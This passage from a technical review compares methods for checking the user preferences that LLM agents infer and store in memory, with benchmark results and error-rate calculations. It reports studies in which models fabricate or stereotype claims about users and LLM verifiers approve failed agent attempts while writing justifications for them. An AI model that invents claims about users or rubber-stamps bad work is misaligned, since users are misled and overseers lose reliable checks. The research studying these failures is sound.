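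In the compact car calculation, the probability that the user wanted an economy ticket was only about 0.44 after a single rental, but an agent that had already stored "prefers budget options" as a fact would act as though it were 0.8.

A method might still guess broadly for two reasons. The generator needs a hypothesis to test in later sessions, and "accepts modest options" is more useful for that than a note about films. The guess also has a good chance of being right in this benchmark, because every preference the benchmark rewards applies to several functions. But a real user's taste in films may have nothing to do with their taste in hotels, so an agent for real users would do better to leave the memory unchanged after one film search and wait for a different kind of decision, or to store the general version explicitly as a guess.

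Once the hypothesis is in memory, the model can no longer see how little evidence supports it. In the earlier version, the prompt that Yoon and colleagues published for using a memory tells the model to work out missing arguments by "applying the user's stable behavioral patterns". A guess from one film search would therefore be presented to the model as a stable pattern. The prompt also forbids invented values and lets the model fill in an argument only if the memory or earlier calls reasonably support it. However, a memory that favours modest options would count as reasonable support for a two-star hotel, so these safeguards can't correct an error that the verifier has missed.

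The hypothesis that the verifier accepts in the second session of the trace has the opposite fault. It is nearly empty, so it gives an agent almost nothing to act on. No choice the user could make would contradict it, which makes it hard to reject on evidence and means it can't conflict with earlier or later sessions. It isn't over-specific either. Only the actionability criterion could rule it out, and the verifier didn't enforce that criterion strictly enough.

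An empty hypothesis won't cause a wrong booking, as a false one might, but it replaces whatever the memory contained before. A useful description of the user could be lost this way even if every sentence the verifier approved was true. One test for emptiness is to have the verifier name one value that the hypothesis favours for some future argument and one that it counts against. If the verifier can't name both, the hypothesis shouldn't replace one that passes the test. "Prefers budget options" passes, with economy and first class as the two values.

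### How often candidates pass

The verifier accepts hypotheses more often as the history grows. In Yoon and colleagues' analysis, its acceptance rate for first proposals rises from 39% to about 74%. The share of sessions that end with an accepted hypothesis, whether original or revised, rises from 84% to 95%.

| | Early sessions | Later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at the first attempt | 39% | about 74% |
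| Accepted after revision | 45% | about 21% |
| No candidate accepted | 16% | 5% |

The rise in first-attempt acceptance has at least two possible explanations. The generator's proposals may be better founded because later sessions give it more evidence. But the generator also starts from a memory the verifier approved in an earlier session. If it repeats this memory with small changes, the verifier is likely to approve it again whether or not it is correct. One could separate these explanations by deleting the memory before a late session and measuring how often the generator's first proposal still passes.

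Most rejected proposals are later revised and accepted. In the early sessions, 61% of first proposals fail, and about three-quarters of these failures lead to an accepted revision. In later sessions, about four-fifths do. The user does nothing between the rejection and the acceptance, so the record stays the same. A revision can therefore improve only through better wording or by using a fact in the record that the generator had missed. Some revisions may also be accepted by mistake, since a fallible verifier has more chances to make an error when it sees more candidates.

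The reasons for rejection help explain why the wording becomes vague. Yoon and colleagues examined a sample of 575 rejections and found that insufficient evidence and over-specificity together accounted for 64.4% of them. A refiner can address insufficient evidence by claiming less, and over-specificity by covering more kinds of decision. Writing something vague is an easy way to do both. "Accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones" is somewhat vague, and the nearly empty hypothesis is vaguer still.

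A refiner can also answer both complaints properly if the record allows it. For the user with three different purchases, "prefers budget options when travelling" covers more kinds of decision than "prefers compact cars" and has more evidence behind it. When the record contains only one kind of decision, no such sentence is available. The verifier's feedback should then be to stop and wait for more evidence, but in the loop Yoon and colleagues describe, a rejection always leads to another revision until the limit of five.

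Raising this limit seems to help little. The earlier version of the method allowed three rounds, and Yoon and colleagues found no consistent gain from allowing ten. They concluded that most of the useful corrections come in the first few rounds and that later rounds mostly rephrase the hypothesis. This is to be expected, since the procedure adds no evidence between rounds.

### What the loop costs

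Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cost of running a model depends largely on how many it reads and writes. PREFINE costs very little at the moment of use because its memory is short. In the earlier version, the memory averaged about 23 tokens per user, which was 1.24% of the full history and more than 80% shorter than the memories of the other methods tested. It stayed at 20 to 25 tokens even after ten sessions because each new hypothesis replaces the old one.

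Building the memory takes far more compute than reading it. Each session requires at least two model calls, one for the generator and one for the verifier. If all five revisions fail, it requires twelve: one for the generator, five for the refiner and six for the verifier. The verifier's calls use the most compute because each includes the whole record. Based on the acceptance rates, the verifier runs an average of at least 2.2 times per session in the early sessions and at least 1.4 times in the later ones.

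Whether the loop reads less than full-history prompting, in which the model reads the whole record for every request, depends on how often the user asks for something. Take a history of 15 sessions of equal length, which is about the average in the current benchmark. If every first proposal passed, the verifier would read one session after the first, two after the second and so on, for a total of 120 session lengths. With full-history prompting and one request per session, the model would read all the previous sessions each time, for a total of 105, so the loop saves no reading at that rate even without rejections. With a realistic number of rejections, the user has to make about two requests per session before PREFINE reads less.

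The loop is somewhat less of a burden than its token count suggests, because a small model can do the checking while a larger, more expensive one handles the requests, and the checking happens after the session, when the user isn't waiting for an answer. Giving the verifier only the tool calls, without the conversations, could also remove most of the text it has to process. But then its input would include the user's purchase of heavy metal concert tickets and not his message saying they were for his brother.

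## What other ways are there to check an inferred preference?

Methods of checking an inferred preference differ mainly in what evidence they use, whether they judge a hypothesis as a whole or in parts, and whether they return a verdict or a score. PREFINE's verifier checks the whole hypothesis against the existing record and accepts or rejects it. An agent could instead test the hypothesis against the user's next choice, or ask the user. It could also keep the sound parts of a hypothesis and drop the rest, or record how well the hypothesis did as well as whether it passed. Each change affects which errors the check can catch.

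### Learning from edits without a check

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov et al., 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method for writing assistants. The assistant drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits the draft before using it. If the edit is more than minimal, CIPHER uses a language model to infer which preference best explains it, such as "bullet points". It stores this description with a numerical representation of the source document. For a new document, it retrieves the descriptions stored with the one or five most similar earlier documents and follows them.

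CIPHER never compares a new description with earlier edits, so when it misreads an edit, it stores the mistaken description in memory. It tests a description only when the assistant next uses it. If the user then changes little or nothing, CIPHER also stores the description for the new document. Few or no edits are weak evidence that the description is right, because people also leave a draft alone when it is good enough.

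Retrieval limits the damage from a bad description, since the description affects only similar documents. Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 simulating a user who wanted a different style for each type of document. Over 200 documents, the best versions reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Two simpler methods, which inferred one preference for all documents, reduced the editing of emails somewhat but led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all.

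Some wrong descriptions lasted a long time. For abstracts of research papers, the simulated user wanted simple English in the style of a tweet, with emojis. Gao and colleagues published three descriptions that CIPHER learned for these abstracts, from rounds 20, 111 and 193. All three include emojis, but they also include bullet points, which this user wanted only for encyclopedia articles.

Checking the descriptions against the user's edited texts might not have exposed this error, because an edited text keeps much of the agent's draft. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a simulated user who wants a summary about hot dogs written for young children. The agent wrongly believes that the user likes a question-and-answer format and drafts the summary that way. The user simplifies the language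 but leaves the questions in place, so a verifier that read the edited summary would find apparent support for the agent's mistake. When the same user writes the summary from scratch, it consists of two ordinary paragraphs.

### Writing, comparing and scoring the parts

For this reason, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues have the user write independently of the agent. Their method, PROSE, is the successor to one that Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, had introduced a year earlier. Both methods work as follows:

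1. The agent does the same writing task as the user, following its current description of the user's preferences.
2. A language model compares the two texts and revises the description to account for the differences.
3. The agent writes a new text from the revised description, and the comparison repeats. PREDICT allows three revisions per text, and PROSE allowed five in its experiments.
4. The model splits the description into components, such as "use emojis".
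5. The model scores each component against relevant earlier texts by the user, and the method drops components with a low average.

The first three steps test a description by what the agent does with it. PREFINE's verifier once accepted a nearly empty hypothesis. In PROSE, an empty description would leave the agent's text unchanged, so the text would still differ from the user's and the model would have a reason to revise. The PROSE prompt also includes the instruction "Do not qualify, dilute, or soften existing preferences", which should discourage the kind of revision that turned "prefers" into "accepts" in PREFINE. The model doesn't always follow this instruction. In one published trace, "use rhetorical questions" became "use rhetorical questions strategically" two revisions later, although the user's true preference contained no such limit.

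Because the comparison involves only one text by the user, the model may mistake any feature of that text for a preference. After reading a story about particular people, it may add "include personal details about characters". The last two steps are there to remove such components. If $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the user's earlier texts and $s(c, w_i)$ is the score of component $c$ against text $w_i$, then the component's average is

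$$v(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(c, w_i).$$

The model chooses each score from five options, ranging from −2 (the text strongly contradicts the preference) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (the text strongly confirms it). PREDICT drops a component if its average score is below 0.25. For PROSE, the best threshold was 0.25 with the smallest model, 0.5 with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 0.75 with Qwen2.5-72B.

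With invented scores for three earlier texts, the calculation looks like this:

| Component | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use emojis | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | stays |
| Include personal details about characters | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | goes |

A verifier that checked the whole description at once would have to accept or reject the emojis and the personal details together. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give this as a reason for splitting descriptions into components. In PREFINE, a new preference can also erase an old one. Splitting would prevent this, because the agent could add the new preference as a separate component.

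However, splitting can remove a condition that made a preference correct. "Prefers cheap hotels when travelling alone" could become "prefers cheap hotels" and "travels alone", and the agent might then book a cheap hotel for a family holiday.

Averaging also hides information. Suppose a user spends little on two solo trips and a lot on two family trips. "Prefers budget options" might score 2, 2, −2 and −2, which averages to 0, the same as a preference the record has no bearing on. The individual scores show that the preference probably depends on something, but the average doesn't, so the method drops the component when it should narrow it. Neutral scores can also make a preference fail when it matters only occasionally, even if nothing contradicts it. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 average 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.75.

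PREFINE would send a rejected hypothesis to the refiner, but PROSE deletes a rejected component. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report a case in which PROSE deleted a useful component. The user liked rhetorical questions, the model wrote "use rhetorical questions sparingly", and the check discarded the component because the user's texts contained more than a few. Removing "sparingly" would have corrected it. PROSE partly compensates by collecting components from every version of the description, so a better wording from an earlier round can survive.

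The scoring step is suited to catching over-specific and unsupported components if the user has written several texts. It is much less suited to catching over-broad ones, because the method retrieves earlier texts that are relevant to the current task. If the task is an email to a friend, for example, the method may retrieve three cheerful emails that support "use emojis", but not the letter of condolence that could contradict it. The PROSE benchmark cannot reveal this problem because it treats each type of document as belonging to a separate user.

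PREDICT was also built to work outside writing. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues simulated users who walk across a grid and collect objects whose shapes or colours they like. These users also pick up objects they don't care about if those lie on the shortest route, and the description the model receives doesn't show which ones they picked up for that reason. As with the compact car at the nearly empty rental firm, a choice can result from circumstances as well as taste. The objects are in new random positions each time, so more examples gradually separate taste from circumstances. PREDICT requires three examples here before it drops a component, compared with two for writing. More examples would not help if circumstances stayed the same, for instance if one rental firm only ever stocked compacts.

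### Checking by prediction

Another way to test a hypothesis is to work out what it implies about particular cases and count how often that is right. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, did this with abstract rules. In one task, GPT-4 saw lists of numbers with an output for each list. The rule "select the smallest item" might fit the first two examples and fail on the third, while "select the first item" fits all three. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules at a time, and a program applied each rule $h$ to the examples $D$ and computed the share it got right:

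$$s(h, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{1}[h(x) = y].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, and the term in the sum is 1 if the rule turns $x$ into $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-4 then received the failed examples and revised the best rule, for up to three rounds. On new examples, the resulting rules completely solved 61% of the list tasks, compared with 40% when GPT-4 predicted the outputs directly.

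But the examples that test such a rule are the same ones that suggested it. On tasks that involved translating invented commands, choosing from five candidate rules per round solved 85% of the tasks, compared with 95% when there was only one candidate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the selection may have favoured rules that fitted the given examples but generalised poorly. An agent that scored preferences this way would give "prefers compact cars" full marks on the car rentals it was inferred from. The agent also couldn't use a program to do the scoring, because a language model has to decide whether an economy ticket follows from "prefers budget options".

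An agent can avoid testing a hypothesis on the data that produced it by waiting for new data. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that plays games against others whose strategies it doesn't know. A language model writes several hypotheses about an opponent, such as "always plays rock", and uses each of them to predict the opponent's next move. Every hypothesis has a value $V$, which changes after each move according to

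$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a hypothesis reaches 0.7, the agent plans around it until its value falls below 0.7 again. If no hypothesis has reached that level, the agent uses the newest one.

If a hypothesis starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it passes on the fourth. One wrong prediction then lowers the value to 0.23, and the hypothesis needs three more correct ones to pass again. A single error always disqualifies a hypothesis for a while, since even a value of 1 would drop to 0.4.

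This strictness suits opponents who follow a fixed program, but people are less consistent. If a correct hypothesis predicts a user's choices 80% of the time, its value will average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, below the threshold. An agent for real users would need a lower threshold or smaller steps. The method otherwise detects changes of taste well because recent predictions count most, but either adjustment would make it slower to notice them.

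In a repeated game based on rock, paper, scissors, Cross and colleagues' agent earned more than Reflexion and the other baselines in all nine scenarios, over five runs each. Without the scoring, GPT-4 worked out the right strategy only some of the time. The largest gain came from keeping any earlier hypotheses instead of only the newest, and keeping more than three added little. This suggests that an agent with one short memory might do better if it also kept a few rival hypotheses and used the user's later choices to pick between them. Cross and colleagues mention chatbots that learn hidden preferences as a future application, but they tested only games.

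Testing predictions can expose an unsupported hypothesis once they start to fail, but whether it exposes an over-specific one depends on the scoring. "Prefers compact cars" makes no prediction about a restaurant, so if the agent doesn't score such cases, the hypothesis can keep a perfect record without being useful. Counting a missing prediction as a failure would fix this, but it would also penalize a narrow preference that is correct. It may be fairer to score how often a hypothesis makes a prediction separately from how often its predictions are right.

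An inferred preference can also predict a user's choices correctly but be wrong about the reason for them, as with the parent at the golf course. Because "prefers budget options" fits many people, a fair test would compare predictions based on it with those the same model makes without any information about the user. The test should exclude bookings the agent made because of the hypothesis.

### Testing on choices held back from the record

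Waiting for new choices takes time, but an agent can get some of the same benefit by setting aside part of the existing record and testing the inferred preference on it. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to people's choices between two chatbot replies. Each person typically supplied only 5 to 15 choices to learn from.

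In SynthesizeMe, a language model guesses which reply a person preferred in some of their past choices and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It does this ten times with different random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the choices held back. The model uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of the person. SynthesizeMe then runs ten more trials with the persona to select which past choices to include as examples in the final prompt.

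An explanation can predict a choice correctly and still be wrong. With two replies to choose from, a random guess is right half the time, and a person may have picked a reply for its content when the explanation attributes the choice to tone. The held-back choices are meant to filter out such accidents, but there are very few of them. If three choices are held back and ten candidate explanations make independent random predictions, each has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three right, so the chance that at least one does is $1 - (7/8)^{10}$, or about 74%. With five choices held back, it is still 27%. The real candidates are neither random nor independent, but picking the best of ten on so little evidence will sometimes select one that was right by luck.

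SynthesizeMe also tests the explanations before it writes the persona, and never compares results with and without the finished persona for a given user. A false sentence could therefore enter at the last step. Ryan and colleagues did compare the parts of the method across all users, with real choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge anonymous chatbots:

| Information given to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
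|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% |
| Selected examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% |

The figures are the percentages of choices that the model predicted correctly, with margins of about 4 points either way. Examples improved the larger model's result, and adding the persona to them brought no further gain. The differences for the smaller model are within the margins, although a persona prompt borrowed from the larger model raised its result with examples to 61.6%. The numbers are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs of replies on which five automatic judges strongly disagreed. Still, the results are a reason to test whether a written preference works better than showing the model some of the user's past choices.

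### Rules that the user helps to write

The methods so far work from behaviour alone. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method for household assistants and similar agents, which starts by asking the user questions. A language model looks through sample tasks for features on which the options differ, such as the temperature of a drink, and asks about the ones the user hasn't yet mentioned. It then turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules.

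CLIPR afterwards tracks how often the user agrees with its decisions. Once it has a baseline, it considers asking another question only when accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average. If accuracy has averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, that means a result below 68%. When the user's answer leads to new rules $R_{\text{new}}$, CLIPR adopts them only if

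$$\mathrm{Acc}(R_{\text{new}}, S) \geq \mathrm{Acc}(R, S),$$

where $R$ is the current set of rules, $S$ contains the decisions made under it, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of those decisions that a set of rules gets right. The model can find a revision convincing, but it still has to do at least as well on cases the user has judged. This makes the verdict depend on more than the model's opinion, although the model still has to apply the rules.

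Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this condition with a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers. Across three sets of tasks, CLIPR accepted 8 of the 33 resulting revisions, and the condition improved accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. Some of the 8 may have been harmless, but a false rule can also pass because the test contains nothing that would contradict it. For example, a rule that the user always flies first class would not lower accuracy on a record of drink and snack choices. Because $S$ covers only decisions made under the current rules, a revision could also undo an earlier revision's improvement without failing the test.

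After the first checks, only a drop in accuracy triggers another question in CLIPR, so a rule that has been wrong from the start may never trigger one. The method also assumes that the user accepts or corrects every decision and that preferences stay the same.

With simulated users and four language models, CLIPR chose the preferred option in 83%, 48% and 67% of cases in the three sets of tasks. GATE, a method that asks questions but keeps the conversation instead of writing rules, reached 64%, 34% and 60%. The difference is not due only to the check, since CLIPR also writes and revises explicit rules.

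The following table compares the designs, including PREFINE, and gives one error that each could easily miss.

| Method | Evidence | What it judges | Result | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Size of the next edit | Description in use | Keep or infer again | A misread edit |
| PREFINE | Existing record | Whole hypothesis | Verdict with reasons | An over-broad or nearly empty hypothesis |
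| PREDICT and PROSE | User's text for the same task, then earlier texts | Description, then its components | Revision, then average score | A preference too broad for other kinds of text |
| Rule refinement | Examples that suggested the rule | Whole rule | Share reproduced | An over-specific rule |
| Hypothetical Minds | Next move | Whole hypothesis | Running score | A correct prediction for the wrong reason |
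| SynthesizeMe | Choices held back | Sets of explanations | Accuracy, best of ten | A false sentence in the persona |
| CLIPR | Decisions the user has judged | Whole set of rules | Verdict based on accuracy | A false rule about a new kind of decision |

### Asking the user to confirm

The agent can ask the user, who knows things that may never appear in the record, such as that parking is difficult or that the concert tickets were for his brother, so one question can settle something that a hundred observations would not. Asking is particularly useful for catching hypotheses that are too broad, because the agent can ask about a kind of decision that hasn't come up yet.

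The agent should ask the user to confirm the exact sentence it intends to store, since the agent can misrepresent even a clear answer. In a conversation that Hyk and Saisubramanian published from their user study, CLIPR asked whether the user wanted drinks with a meal cold or hot. The user answered, "Cold, always". CLIPR stored "Always serve drinks cold", which also covers a drink on a winter afternoon with no meal. The user also wanted to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, which CLIPR stored as "after lunch". Both changes affect when the preference applies, and the user could easily have corrected them on seeing the rules.

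However, people may agree with a description too readily. Of the 30 participants in the study, 29 agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences, but the agent using those rules chose correctly in 84% of kitchen decisions similar to the sample tasks and 87% of less familiar ones. The agent's errors don't prove that participants overlooked mistakes in the rules, because a model can misapply a correct rule. But almost anyone might accept "accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones" as a description of themselves. People also have preferences they are unaware of, as Ryan and colleagues point out, and participants in the flight experiment often chose against their stated preferences. Even after a user confirms a description, the agent still has to check whether it predicts their choices.

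A question about a concrete case is harder to agree to without thinking. A user may easily say yes to "Do you prefer budget options?", while "Should I book economy for the family trip too?" checks whether the preference extends to family trips. The agent can then save the answer along with the case it covers.

Questions take the user's time, so the agent should save them for cases where the answer would change what it does. Suppose "prefers compact cars" and "prefers budget options" are equally probable. If the user needs another rental car, both lead to a compact, and the agent can book it without asking. If the user wants a flight, only the budget preference favours economy, so a question is more useful.

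## How reliable is a language model as the verifier?

A verifier can make two kinds of error: it can accept a bad hypothesis into memory (a false acceptance) or reject a good one (a false rejection). PREFINE uses one model to propose, check and revise hypotheses, so whatever causes errors in its proposals may also cause errors in its checks.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures how often models claim more about a user than they know, and how well they notice it. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional users with 15 attributes each. The model is given only three facts about a user, for example that she works as a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat. It then does six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. Twelve models produced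 143,616 claims, which a separate judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted into four categories.

| Category | Relation to the three facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates them | Enjoys rock climbing, from "I went rock climbing last weekend" |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step beyond them | May be a night owl, from a message about watching a series until 4 am |
| Stereotype | Relies on what people in a group are supposedly like | Has a modern, functional home, because she is a software engineer |
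| Fabricated | No basis in them | Wants a partner who shares her passion for adventure |

Earlier sections called stereotyped and fabricated claims "unsupported". They made up 35% to 49% of each model's claims, with an average of 41.6%. Some may be true, because the judge categorized claims using only the three facts. To test the judge, a person labelled 400 claims without seeing its labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

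The rates depend heavily on the task. Describing the user's home almost forces a model to invent things, and 58% of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27% for the birthday gift. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. A claim can be unsupported without being incorrect, so the two measures aren't quite comparable. But a generator's task is much more like listing and explaining inferences, so its proposals are probably better founded than the 35% to 49% suggests.

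### Models that check their own claims

After each task, the model listed the claims in its own response and sorted them into the same four categories. The table compares this self-audit with the judge's verdict for six of the models.

| Model | Unsupported claims, by self-audit | Unsupported claims, by the judge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
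| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49.0% | 37.6% | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% | 0.81 |

Models that labeled fewer of their own claims unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims, according to the judge. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two percentages was −0.60, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. With so few models, this estimate is uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to +0.06). Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label, and some label almost everything reasonable. A developer who chose the model that reported the fewest unsupported claims would have picked Qwen3-8B, which the judge rated worst.

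The last column, AUROC, measures how well a model can tell its better responses from its worse ones. The study divides the responses into a worse half and a better half by the share of unsupported claims the judge found. AUROC is the probability that the model's own audit finds a larger share of unsupported claims in a random response from the worse half than in one from the better half, where a tie counts as 0.5. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The twelve models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-4o mini scored lowest. These scores apply only to whole responses. Because the self-audit and the judge split responses into claims differently, the study can't show whether a model would pick out the one bad claim in a good response.

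If one model plays all three roles in a loop, its verdicts may contain useful information, but its acceptance rate means little because a lenient model would pass most candidates and a strict one would reject most, whatever their quality. One could instead have the model score each candidate and use human-labelled examples to set that model's passing score.

The greater danger is that the generator and verifier share assumptions. A model that associates software engineers with minimalist flats may propose that an engineer prefers them and then judge that proposal reasonable. PREFINE partly guards against this by having its verifier work from a separate prompt and read the whole record. Yoon and colleagues also found that the loop performed almost as well with Qwen3-8B in all three roles as with the larger Gemma 4 12B. A model with a poor self-audit in MirageBench can therefore run the loop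 almost as well as a larger model, at least on a benchmark with only five kinds of preference.

Later sessions may not correct what the verifier misses. In a pilot with only two users, Sun and colleagues had models update a memory over eight rounds of conversation. No model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept the inference "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. However, the prompt told models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them.

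### How many of PREFINE's final hypotheses are right

Yoon and colleagues checked by hand what their loop had stored at the end of each of the benchmark's 459 histories. They labelled a hypothesis aligned if it captured the preference the benchmark assigned to the user, and contradictory if it expressed an incompatible one. 380 hypotheses (82.8%) were aligned and 79 (17.2%) were contradictory.

Tool calls scored lower when the hypothesis was wrong. The benchmark scores calls from 0 to 100, rewarding correct arguments and penalising wrong or missing ones. When the request came without a conversation, the average score was 62.9 for histories with an aligned hypothesis and 52.1 for those with a contradictory one. When the conversation supplied some of the arguments, the scores were 73.7 and 70.2. The hypothesis may not account for the whole difference, since a confusing history can both lead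 the loop to a wrong hypothesis and make the request harder to answer.

The 82.8% is probably a generous estimate. In the 164 histories that support several preferences, an inferred preference had to capture only one of them to count as aligned. The labels also don't test whether a preference is too broad, so "wants the cheapest of everything in life" could count as aligned because it captures a preference for low cost. And a loop that favoured "prefers budget options" for everyone would often be right, because 1,080 of the benchmark's requests call for a cheap option and only 113 for an expensive one.

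All 79 contradictory hypotheses had passed the verifier, but 17.2% isn't its false acceptance rate. To calculate that rate, we would need to know how many bad candidates it checked and how many of them it passed.

### Agreement bias

Researchers have measured these error rates for other kinds of work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and judge one another's feedback. People had labelled all the feedback from six of the models. As judges, most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this problem. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

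Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency to approve "agreement bias". They showed models about 1,300 attempts by agents to complete tasks on websites and desktop computers, such as adding the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The benchmarks' scripts determined which attempts had succeeded. Some models approved most of the failed attempts and wrote reasoning that justified them.

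Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the check into two steps. The model first gets only the task and the starting screen, and describes what a successful attempt would involve. It then judges the actual attempt with that description in its context.

| Verifier | False acceptances | False rejections | False acceptances, two steps | False rejections, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
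| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 4% | 49% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 4% | 35% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 6% | 24% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 14% | 13% | 15% |

The two-step check caused some extra false rejections but prevented many more false acceptances. A preference verifier could work the same way, reading the record and writing its own account of the user before it sees the candidate preference. However, Andrade and colleagues tested the method only on agents' actions.

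The stronger models in the table made fewer false acceptances, and newer models may make fewer still. But PREFINE's main experiments used a fairly small model as the verifier, so the upper rows are still relevant.

PREFINE's verifier seems to accept proposals less readily than the judges in Jain and colleagues' study. In early sessions it accepted 39% of first proposals. If it accepted good proposals at least as often as bad ones, it accepted at most 39% of the bad ones. But it may also have rejected good proposals, and Yoon and colleagues did not report how many of its rejections were correct.

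### Do models look for evidence against a hypothesis?

To catch a bad hypothesis, a verifier has to consider what would count against it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) used a version of a 1960 psychology experiment to test whether models do this. The model sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6. It then guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers and learns whether they follow the real rule, repeating this for up to 45 turns. A model that guesses "even numbers" and tests 8, 10, 12 will get a "yes" even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake.

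Most of the models mainly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, it tried about one test that didn't fit its guess for every seven that did, and it found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about two that didn't fit for every three that did, and it found the rule in 73% of games. Reasoning at length helped the Qwen models find the rule more often, but it didn't make them test their guesses more critically.

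Two prompts that told models to consider the opposite raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for the six models that reasoned first. The results were less consistent without reasoning. One of the prompts, which asked for both the rule and its complement, made three of the five models do worse.

A preference verifier can choose which parts of the record to examine, though it can't propose new choices for the user to make. If a hypothesis is too broad, the verifier should look for counterexamples among the cases it covers, such as times when a supposedly thrifty user paid more. If the hypothesis is too specific, the verifier should look at other kinds of decision, which a more general hypothesis may also explain. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad hidden rules, so their game resembles the second case.

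### What happens when a rejected candidate gets another try

Even a fairly strict verifier can let a bad hypothesis through if it sees enough of them. PREFINE allows one proposal and five revisions per session. Suppose all six are bad and the verifier wrongly passes a bad candidate with probability $f = 0.1$, independently each time. The probability that at least one of $n$ candidates gets through is

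$$1 - (1 - f)^n = 1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

A verifier that accepts one bad candidate in ten would therefore store a bad hypothesis in nearly half of such sessions. The table also shows the effect of ten revisions, or eleven candidates.

| False acceptance rate | 1 candidate | 6 candidates | 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, independent | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| 10%, independent | 10% | 47% | 69% |
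| 22%, independent | 22% | 77% | 93% |
| 10%, correlation of 0.7 | 10% | 17% | 19% |

The last row does not assume that the verifier's verdicts are independent. Independence is unrealistic because the same model reads the same record each time. A verifier that recognizes that one film search proves little will probably recognize it again after the next revision. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between repeated votes by the same model on which of two answers is better at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. In the last row, the probability of a false acceptance varies between records according to a beta distribution with an average of 10% and a correlation of 0.7. The verifier is then wrong nearly every time on some records and hardly ever on most. Successive revisions differ more than repeated votes on one question,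 so the true figure for six candidates may well lie between the 17% in this row and the 47% under independence.

The calculation also assumes that $f$ stays the same, although the refiner writes each revision in response to the verifier's objections. The revisions may get better, or they may only get harder to object to, as in the film search.

The assumption that all the candidates are bad matters most. Let $g$ be the probability that a candidate is good and $a$ the probability that the verifier accepts a good one. If these stay constant and the tries are independent, the share of bad hypotheses among those accepted is

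$$\frac{(1-g)f}{(1-g)f + ga}.$$

With $g = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, 10% of the hypotheses the verifier accepts are bad. Allowing more revisions doesn't change this share, because they add good and bad hypotheses in the same proportion. But if the record doesn't support any useful hypothesis, $g$ is 0 and every hypothesis the verifier accepts is bad. Retries are therefore riskiest for new users and for users with no relevant preference.

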